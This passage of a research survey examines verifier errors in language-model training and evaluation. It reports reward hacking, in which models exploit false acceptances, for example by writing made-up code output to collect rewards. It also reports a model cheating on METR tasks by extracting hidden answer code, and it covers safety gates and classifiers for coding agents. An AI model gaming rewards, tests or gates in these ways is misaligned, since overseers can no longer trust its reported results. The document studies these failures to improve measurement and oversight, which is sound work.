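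In a test where the verifier's errors depended on the format of the answer, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With the errors of real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction's derivation assumes that all good outputs are equally likely to be rejected and all bad ones equally likely to be accepted. Zhu and Kang (2026) broke this assumption by filling the answer key with the model's own mistakes, and the survey reports that the forward correction then failed even with the true error rates.

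### Errors that the generator can learn

Real verifiers often make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the output. Training changes how often that feature appears, so f and r change too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors with models that had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to a perfect verifier and still know how often the model was right.

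They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. Two other GRPO variants gave similar results. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on 500 new problems after training.

| Errors added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
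| Random, r = 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, r = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random, f = 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, f = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
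| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the format that the verifier rejected, then improved almost as they would have without errors. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so r was close to 100% at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, although J had started close to zero.

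The delay was sometimes harmful. OLMo finished 9 points lower when the verifier rejected answers without the marker, and 13.5 points lower with random false rejections at a rate of 50%. At that rate, random false acceptances lowered OLMo's score less than random false rejections did, but they lowered Qwen's more. These results do not support a general rule that one kind of random error is worse.

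Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, f rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so rewards no longer differed within each group and learning plateaued. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and learning again plateaued. When it rewarded "python", they wrote code and made up its output. This earned the full reward, so they lost the ability to do the arithmetic and their accuracy collapsed.

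The results were similar across three random seeds and with a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions behaved differently. It never wrote "python", so that error had no effect. But accepting nearly correct answers, which had caused a plateau in the other models, made its accuracy decline at all but the strictest tolerance.

### What decides between a plateau and a collapse?

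Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes with two quantities. The trigger frequency is the share of outputs that contain the trigger before training. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would have if the verifier made no errors. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct. In a large group, a correct answer then has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the answers containing the trigger are correct, the conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 10% are correct, it is −0.25.

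They chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers, and trained a separate model for each, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Trigger frequency | Conditional advantage | Share of correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
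| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct reasoning spread and caused a plateau, even when they were rare at first. Phrases associated with mistakes died out and did no harm if they were rare, but caused a collapse if they were common. After training with "reason step by", for instance, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering.

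The theory of Rad and colleagues may explain why frequency matters. In their equations, the accepted behaviour that is most common at the start displaces the others. An output with the trigger always earns the full reward, so training reinforces it as much as a correct answer. If correct answers are already more common than the trigger, they may displace it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Egashira and colleagues also observed collapse when false acceptances were very rare at the start.

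The initial error rates are therefore poor predictors of final accuracy. The phrase "Reason step by" appeared in about 13% of answers and the verifier never rejected a correct one, so J started near 0.87, slightly better than for the running example's test suite, but the model ended up with almost no correct answers. Removing false acceptances can also make training worse. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial f than one that accepted them on both sides, but it also led to lower final accuracy, probably because the rewards pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

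A trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it.

### Why false rejections fade and false acceptances spread

Suppose a test suite rejects every bad patch, but also every good patch that renames a function. Good patches that keep the old name pass, so training favours them. The coding model stops renaming functions, and the false rejection rate falls.

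Now suppose that the suite instead accepts every patch that hides an error message without fixing the fault. If 5% of bad patches do this at first, f is 5%. But these patches get the same reward as real fixes and are usually easier to write, so training makes them more common and f rises towards 100%. Training moves the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, so wrongly rejected outputs become rarer and wrongly accepted ones more common. If the suite is used only to filter patches, and the model isn't trained on its verdicts, f stays at 5%.

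A model can learn to avoid a false rejection only if some other good output passes. Egashira and colleagues note that training on a subject can achieve nothing if the verifier rejects every correct answer in it. Some false acceptances are hard to exploit. When their verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, f mostly stayed below 30% and learning was merely slower.

Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten helped, so that learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A project that trains on a quick test suite and sometimes on a thorough one might therefore get a model that fixes faults but still hides error messages.

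### Evidence from real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues chose the verifier's errors by hand, and the task was simple arithmetic. Real verifiers may have errors that are harder to find. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests for MBPP inflated the reward during training but did not reduce accuracy on held-out problems. They also report that false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. But the survey describes several training runs in which models learned to produce outputs that a judge model wrongly accepted, and some of these runs collapsed.

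Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write code, rewarding it according to another model's predictions of whether each test would pass. Its best score on the real tests was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, but a smaller share of what the small judge accepted was correct. This pattern is consistent with Qwen3 learning to exploit false acceptances, but each judge was used in only one run, and the share of accepted work that is correct also falls when the model being trained gets worse.

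Naturally occurring false rejections do measurable but smaller harm. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics with a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers in unexpected forms. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, these rejections slowed early learning and left the final score at 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. Rechecking added about 6% to the time per step. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* does not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers, so rechecking may have introduced some false acceptances, which are the more dangerous error.

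### Learning only from rejections

A project's tests are often one-sided, because a patch that fails a valid test is certainly wrong but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. The false rejection rate r is then close to zero, while the false acceptance rate f may be high. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes training only on the rejections and treating accepted outputs as unlabelled.

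Ignoring the acceptances can help only if the algorithm is also changed in other ways. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, lowering the probability of every rejected output has the same average effect as raising the probability of every accepted one, because the probabilities add up to 1. When r = 0, Cai and colleagues' forward correction also gives accepted outputs a weight of zero and rejected ones a weight of −1, and the average direction of learning stays the same.

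NOPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, limits in two ways how strongly training pushes down the probability of rejected outputs. First, the push weakens as a rejected output becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With the formula's sharpness set to 1, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength when the output has become ten times less likely. Second, NOPO multiplies the push by the share of outputs in the group that the verifier accepted. If four of 16 patches pass, the weight is 25%. If none pass, the weight is zero, because pushing down all 16 failures could produce a different kind of failure.

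Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on programming, logic and mathematics problems, using verifiers that could detect only some mistakes. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

NOPO did better than GRPO in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was the larger model on mathematics, where GRPO was ahead by half a point. The verifier in that case was a language model that sometimes rejected correct answers.

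Because these scores measure coverage, part of NOPO's lead may come from preserving variety. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that GRPO concentrates on a single accepted approach. Maintainers who merge the first patch to pass would also need to know what share of passing patches are good. NOPO may do little to raise that share, because it never lowers the probability of a bad patch that passes the tests.

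## Which errors do current verifiers make, and how well are they measured?

Training makes false acceptances more common and mostly removes false rejections, so a team needs to know whether its verifier tends to accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. The table combines rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey with measurements Xu and colleagues made before training models with NOPO.

| Verifier | Outputs it checked | f | r |
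|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| A few example tests | Contest programs | 9–18% | 0%, by assumption |
| Checks of format and basic constraints | Logic puzzles | 44–65% | 0%, by assumption |
| Model that checks its own answers | Olympiad mathematics | 88–91% | under 1% |

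The r in the last row follows from the other figures Xu and colleagues report. The rows come from different problems and generators, so small differences between them mean little.

### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a model's response and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. When it errs, it usually rejects a right answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, after confirming on 1,000 examples that they agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On general science questions, Gupta and Joshi reported that matchers accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers.

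A precision of 99% does not by itself show that f is low. If 75% of the answers are right and r is 14%, that precision implies an f of 2.6%. If 95% are right and r is unchanged, it implies an f of 16.5%, because there are fewer wrong answers to accept.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looked for the causes of false rejections. A program rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and four matchers compared each rewrite with the original. Any rejection must be false, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand.

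| Matcher | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites on which it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-stage matcher (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, and simple text cleaning could prevent most of them. The three-stage matcher rejected no correct rewrites but crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. A gate would probably treat a crash or timeout as a rejection, although it needs a different fix.

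Models do not write all these forms equally often, so these percentages do not estimate 1 − r for any real generator. The ranking also depends on the mix of answers, which includes 2,000 artificial ones that Xin added to cover rare forms. Without them, the order reverses, with the string normaliser accepting 87.8% of rewrites and the three-stage matcher 88.3%.

Matchers can also accept wrong answers. The three-stage matcher tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. It accepted 16% of 1,287 answers that were off by one. It accepted all of these when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. On a set of questions about city populations, f for off-by-one errors could be close to 100%.

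Some audits report the share of rejected answers that were correct, which is easy to mistake for r, the share of correct answers that were rejected. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. Most of the mismatches came from ordinary words in the answers, formatting or notation. The matcher had checked about a million answers. If it accepted nearly all the others and they were correct, r was only about 10%.

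Errors in the answer key can cause both false acceptance and false rejection. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the key was incomplete or the matcher had missed an equivalent form.

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it usually errs by accepting programs that fail on others. Xu and colleagues measured f for the example tests that accompany programming contest problems. For programs written by Qwen3-4B, f was 8.7% on the CodeContests benchmark and 12.1% on the TACO benchmark. Yet about a fifth of the accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests, compared with nearly two thirds on TACO. Most of this difference comes from the base rate, since only about 6% of the model's programs for TACO were correct.

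Adding tests reveals more false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests lowered models' measured success by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts. But added tests can be wrong too. When researchers inspected programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed its extended ones, only about half were wrong. Treating the extended tests as correct would have roughly doubled the estimate of the original tests' false acceptances. In another study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

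Tests for real software often make both errors. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a fault and writes a patch, which must pass the tests from the original human fix without breaking older ones. Although three experts had checked every task for unfair tests before its release in 2024, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

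- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One original patch had fixed three faults, and its tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
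- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of tasks rather than of good patches, so it is not a false rejection rate. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, since nobody re-examined the other 362 tasks. The audit provides little evidence about false acceptances, because a task whose tests accept bad patches would usually count as solved and be left out of the sample.

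Strict tests also favour models that have seen the original fix, so the same tests have a lower r for these models than for models that solve the problem afresh. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter required by the tests but missing from the task description. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

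OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later in 2026 audited it too. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

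This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%, so the estimate more than doubles depending on who labels the tasks. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

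Even accurate tests check only part of what maintainers want from a patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. According to METR (2026), the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes the rejections to noise in the maintainers' judgement and adjusts for it by dividing each model's score by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the model patches that passed the tests.

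By the maintainers' standards, the tests have a precision of about 50%. Whether all the other patches that passed are false acceptances depends on what the project requires. Maintainers rejected some for poor style, some for breaking unrelated code, and some for not fixing the fault. If the project requires only working code, just the last two groups count as false acceptances.

The study has several limits. The models could not revise their patches after feedback, which human contributors normally do, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers' judgement is equally erratic for human and model patches.

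METR's check for false rejections was much smaller. The 31 patches that failed the tests covered 27 faults, and maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them (3.7%). This does not clearly conflict with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of tasks had serious flaws. Even if the 27 faults were a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 16%. The two figures also measure different things, because a test can be unfair even when no correct patch in the sample fails it.

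### How false acceptances can distort an evaluation

METR also estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which it had detected cheating.

| Scoring of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
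|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes is false acceptance, and it raises the estimate at least 24-fold. Excluding them removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most to the estimate, so the interval becomes enormous.

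METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure also depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating run it missed still counts as a success.

### Model judges

A model judge reads an output and decides whether it is right, sometimes using an answer key. Many judges lean towards acceptance. In the table at the start of this section, one judge accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, while the rule-based matcher accepted none. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency in a weak judge that scored answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Measured against a panel of stronger models, its false acceptance and false rejection rates were 10.3% and 6.8% on medical questions, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science questions.

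Xu and colleagues found an extreme bias toward acceptance in models checking their own olympiad answers. Each model looked for errors and accepted an answer if it found none. The smaller model flagged only 12.5% of its wrong answers. Nearly all its rejections were correct, but its acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Of the answers it accepted, 53.7% were right, compared with about 50.5% of all its answers. A model may well overlook a mistake it has just made, and under this rule it then accepts the wrong answer.

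Judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that the first judge was right to accept an answer.

Other judges reject correct answers more often than they accept incorrect ones. The reward model in the table rejected 39% of correct responses and accepted 2% of incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues gave several judges the answer key and tested them only on answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected. About 17% of those answers were right. A general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters accepted 51% of the right answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right. This implies a false rejection rate (r) of 49% and a false acceptance rate (f) of about 2%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends toward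 false acceptance or false rejection depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

### Proof checkers

The Lean kernel almost never makes a mistake when checking a proof against a formal statement, so its false acceptances and false rejections come from formal statements that do not match the intended claim.

If a formal statement mistakenly assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. The kernel will then correctly accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement about differences may be easier to prove than its writer intended, or may be false. Omitting a condition, such as that a number is not zero, can also make a true claim false. The formal statement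 then has no proof, and the gate rejects every correct solution to the original problem.

Such mistakes occur even in benchmarks used to compare models. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), which reported 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks. Some inflate scores, such as trivially true statements, and others lower them, such as statements that nobody can prove. The audit established 398 of the findings by mechanical proof, so the total is better read as a count of warnings than as an error rate.

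One system translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then proves it. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are correct and the other 15.5% are wrong despite having a valid proof.

### Why false acceptances are hard to measure

A project can estimate r by rechecking a sample of its rejections, as Cai and colleagues do during training. They say f is often harder to estimate. A project rarely has reason to recheck a patch that passed, and bad patches become scarcer as the coding model improves. Similarly, *TinyV* rechecked only rejected answers, and OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so neither could reveal many false acceptances. A verifier's reputation for erring in one direction may therefore partly reflect which cases people checked.

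Even when someone rechecks an accepted output, it may be hard to establish that it is bad. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that either certifies an answer or declines to. It certified 105 answers to difficult exam questions, and 96 of them matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%). The other nine were defensible under a different convention or reading of the question. Counting them as correct raises precision to 100% (96.5% to 100%). The two intervals do not overlap, so the marking rule matters more here than sampling error.

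Reasoning is harder to label than final answers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), language models audited 105 chains of reasoning that a verifier had certified on graduate-level science questions. The auditors accepted most of the chains, but pairs of auditors agreed little more often than expected by chance. Two auditors who each accepted 95% of chains at random would agree on about 90% of them. One auditor rejected 25 chains that had reached the right answer. No person checked the chains, so the verifier may have wrongly accepted these 25, or the auditor may have wrongly rejected them.

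Finally, the false acceptance rate f depends on the model that generates the outputs. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that test suites accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model writes them. Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern for a judge without an answer key, whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator became stronger. Huang and colleagues found that answer matchers also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder questions with more complex answers. A rate measured with last year's coding model may therefore be far too low for this year's.

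### How many bad outputs does an audit need?

Suppose a project wants to show that f is below 0.1%. It collects n bad patches, confirms that each is bad, and runs the tests on them. If f were 0.1%, the chance that the tests would reject all n is 0.999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that f is lower, the project needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The project therefore needs about 3,000 confirmed bad patches if the verifier accepts none of them, about 4,740 if it accepts one, and about 6,290 if it accepts two. In general, if a verifier accepts none of n bad outputs, the 95% upper bound on f is about 3/n. The project must fix the size of the audit in advance, because adding patches until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

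A verifier that meets the target may still fail the audit. If f is 0.05%, half the limit, the tests have only a 22% chance of rejecting all 2,995 bad patches.

Finding the bad patches may be most of the work. If 70% of the coding model's patches are bad, the maintainers have to examine about 4,300 to find 3,000 bad ones. If only 10% are bad, they have to examine about 30,000, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

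Their labels also have to be extremely accurate. If one in 1,000 of the patches labelled bad is actually good, the sample contains about three good patches. The tests will probably accept most of these, and the audit will wrongly count those as false acceptances.

The formula assumes that the bad patches are independent. If the 3,000 patches are ten attempts at each of 300 faults, and the attempts at each fault share the same mistake, the project has tested only 300 mistakes, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new mathematics problems from existing ones, reports an audit with a similar dependence. Experts found no errors in 209 generated problems that the system had accepted. Treating these problems as independent gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the share of accepted problems that are wrong. But the problems came from 149 families, each with a shared program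 for calculating answers, and counting each family once raises the bound to 2.0%. This share is a different quantity from f.

Projects that are short of bad outputs can make their own. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a test of a verifier on 200 cases, of which 100 were expected to be valid and 100 were deliberately changed to make them invalid. Two annotators judged the cases without seeing the expected labels and agreed on 96% of them. Measured against their judgments after they resolved their disagreements, the verifier made two false acceptances and two false rejections, a rate of 2% for each. With only 100 invalid cases, f could still be as high as about 6%. More importantly, the test used planted errors, and a coding model's own mistakes may be much harder to detect.

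### Auditing both sides of the gate

A project can estimate both rates by rechecking random samples of accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose the test suite has checked 10,000 patches, accepting 3,050 and rejecting 6,950, and the maintainers recheck 200 from each group. They find 23 bad patches among the accepted ones and nine good patches among the rejected ones. Scaling up gives:

| | Good (estimated) | Bad (estimated) |
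|---|---|---|
| Accepted (3,050) | 2,699 | 351 |
| Rejected (6,950) | 313 | 6,637 |

This gives an f of 351/6,988, or 5.0%, and an r of 313/3,012, or 10.4%. Both estimates are rough. The nine good patches alone leave r uncertain between about 5% and 18%, because each represents 35 patches in the full set.

Sampling accepted patches can also reduce the number of checks needed to show that f is low. Suppose 70% of patches are bad and the tests accept 27% of all patches. If f were 0.1%, about 0.26% of the accepted patches would be bad. Rechecking about 1,160 accepted patches and finding no bad ones would rule out an f that high with 95% confidence, provided the project knows what share of all patches are bad. If 90% of patches were good and r were 10%, it would take about 24,000 checks to show the same thing.

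An audit should report the counts in all four cells and the cases where the verifier returned no verdict or the auditors could not agree. It should state which generator wrote the outputs, how the auditors chose the samples, what standard they used for a good output, and how often they agreed before discussion. Confidence intervals should allow for related outputs. Separate rates for different kinds of output are also useful, since an average can hide a threshold like the one at 10,000. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the verifier's version and settings, and measuring both rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

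Such an audit still does not bound f for a generator that adapts. Suppose one bad patch in 10,000 has a feature that always gets it past the tests. An audit of 3,000 bad patches would miss this feature 74% of the time. The conclusion that f is below 0.1% could be correct for the current coding model. But if the model later learns to produce patches with this feature, f can rise towards 100%.

Searching for bad patches that pass gives some idea of this risk. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a search with a single attempt at each task found a known-incorrect patch that passed for 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. With repeated attempts, the figure rose to 28.5%. These figures are minimums, because a more capable search might succeed on more tasks. Setting a maximum for every generator would require a proof about the verifier itself, as in interactive proofs. Without one,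 the project has to keep rechecking accepted patches and repeat the audit whenever the coding model changes.

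## When is wrongly rejecting good work the worse error?

The argument for a strict gate depends on a false rejection leading to little more than another try. That is roughly true when a coding model can easily write a second patch, but less so when a job needs dozens of approvals, when annoyed users can switch the gate off, when the good work is hard to produce again, or when the delay itself does damage.

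### Fifty approvals in a row

A coding agent runs commands, installs packages and edits files one step at a time, and a gate may check each action before it happens. Suppose a job takes 50 actions, all of them good, and the gate rejects 2% of good actions at random. The chance that the job finishes without being stopped is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 95% of such jobs to finish without a stop, the gate would have to reject only about 0.1% of good actions.

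A wrongful rejection does not have to end the job, because the agent may find another acceptable route. If each action has a probability r of being wrongly rejected and the agent recovers from a share c of those rejections, a job of n actions finishes with probability (1 − r(1 − c))ⁿ. With r = 2% and 50 actions, this is about 60% if c is one half and 90% if c is nine tenths. So compounding is a serious problem only for agents that often fail to find another route.

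*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline or shop customers' requests and must follow the company's rules. In the ungated setup, the model's actions took effect at once. In the two gated setups, the same model made a plan, proposed an action and then checked it. In one of these, the checking instructions also spelled out the company's rules. After a rejection the model could revise its proposal, but the third attempt in a turn went ahead whatever the verdict. The table shows the share of tasks completed in 2,970 runs.

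| Model and setting | No gate | Gate | Gate with explicit rules | Tokens used with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 2.7–2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0–2.2 times |

The gates more than doubled the cost in most settings and barely changed how many tasks the agents completed. Part of the extra cost came from the planning step, which the ungated agent did not have. The gates also did little to make the agents safer. In every setup, the agents completed fewer than 6% of tasks without breaking a rule. They often broke one by making up a customer's details instead of asking for them.

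Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a rejection, but their figures only weakly support this, because the models failed most tasks even without rejections. They succeeded in 18.7% of the gated runs in which the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred, and in 21.3% of the runs with no rejections or errors. Harder tasks probably also lead to more rejections, so the rejections themselves may explain only part of this small gap.

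The study does not separate wrongful rejections from deserved ones, so it gives no estimate of r. It does describe a wrongful rejection that no retry can fix. The verifiers sometimes confused tools that look up a customer with tools that change an order. A verifier that rejects a lookup because the customer's identity is unconfirmed blocks the only way to confirm it. The researchers therefore explicitly instructed the verifiers to approve such lookups.

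The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) interprets the study as evidence that blocked agents look for another way past the check. It also notes that nobody has replicated the finding and rates the certainty as "Very Low". Both models in the study were small, and larger ones may recover better.

Checking every step is expensive even when the verifier stops nothing, so a project that reduces r gets fewer interruptions but still pays for each check. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier scored three or five candidate actions at each step a coding agent took. The agent resolved about 76% of the faults, slightly more than without the verifier, at 2.2 to 2.3 times the total cost. When the researchers told the agent about the verifier and asked it to propose varied options, the share fell to about 70%.

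### Two deployed gates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for gates that approve an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A classifier model reviews most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and can let them through. OpenAI's Auto-review, the separate reviewer for Codex, does a similar job.

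| Gate | r on real actions | f on actions that overstep | 50 good actions with no wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 82% |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% | 64% |

The last column assumes that errors are random and that all 50 actions reach the gate. The companies used different test cases, so the table does not show which gate is better. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 9.7% comes from synthetic cases.

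Anthropic's second stage makes the gate more lenient, which can be sensible when few actions are dangerous. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would on average wrongly block about 850 good ones and miss 0.66 of the ten dangerous ones. The two stages together would wrongly block 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage prevents about 780 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through, so dropping it would make sense only if a missed dangerous action did more than 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A command that could delete a production database might be that harmful, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

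The designers also try to limit the harm from each false rejection. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to bypass the block. According to Anthropic, a false rejection then leads to a single retry, whereas it would be a serious problem if it ended the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system escalates to the user, or ends the job if there is no user interface.

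At r = 0.4%, random errors would almost never produce three blocks in a row, and would produce 20 blocks in total only after about 5,000 good actions. Three in a row therefore suggests that the agent is persisting with something dangerous or that the classifier keeps rejecting something the job needs, and a person can usually tell which.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot, it did so after four of seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. These figures include correct denials, so they do not show how often Codex recovers from wrongful ones.

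### Gates that people switch off

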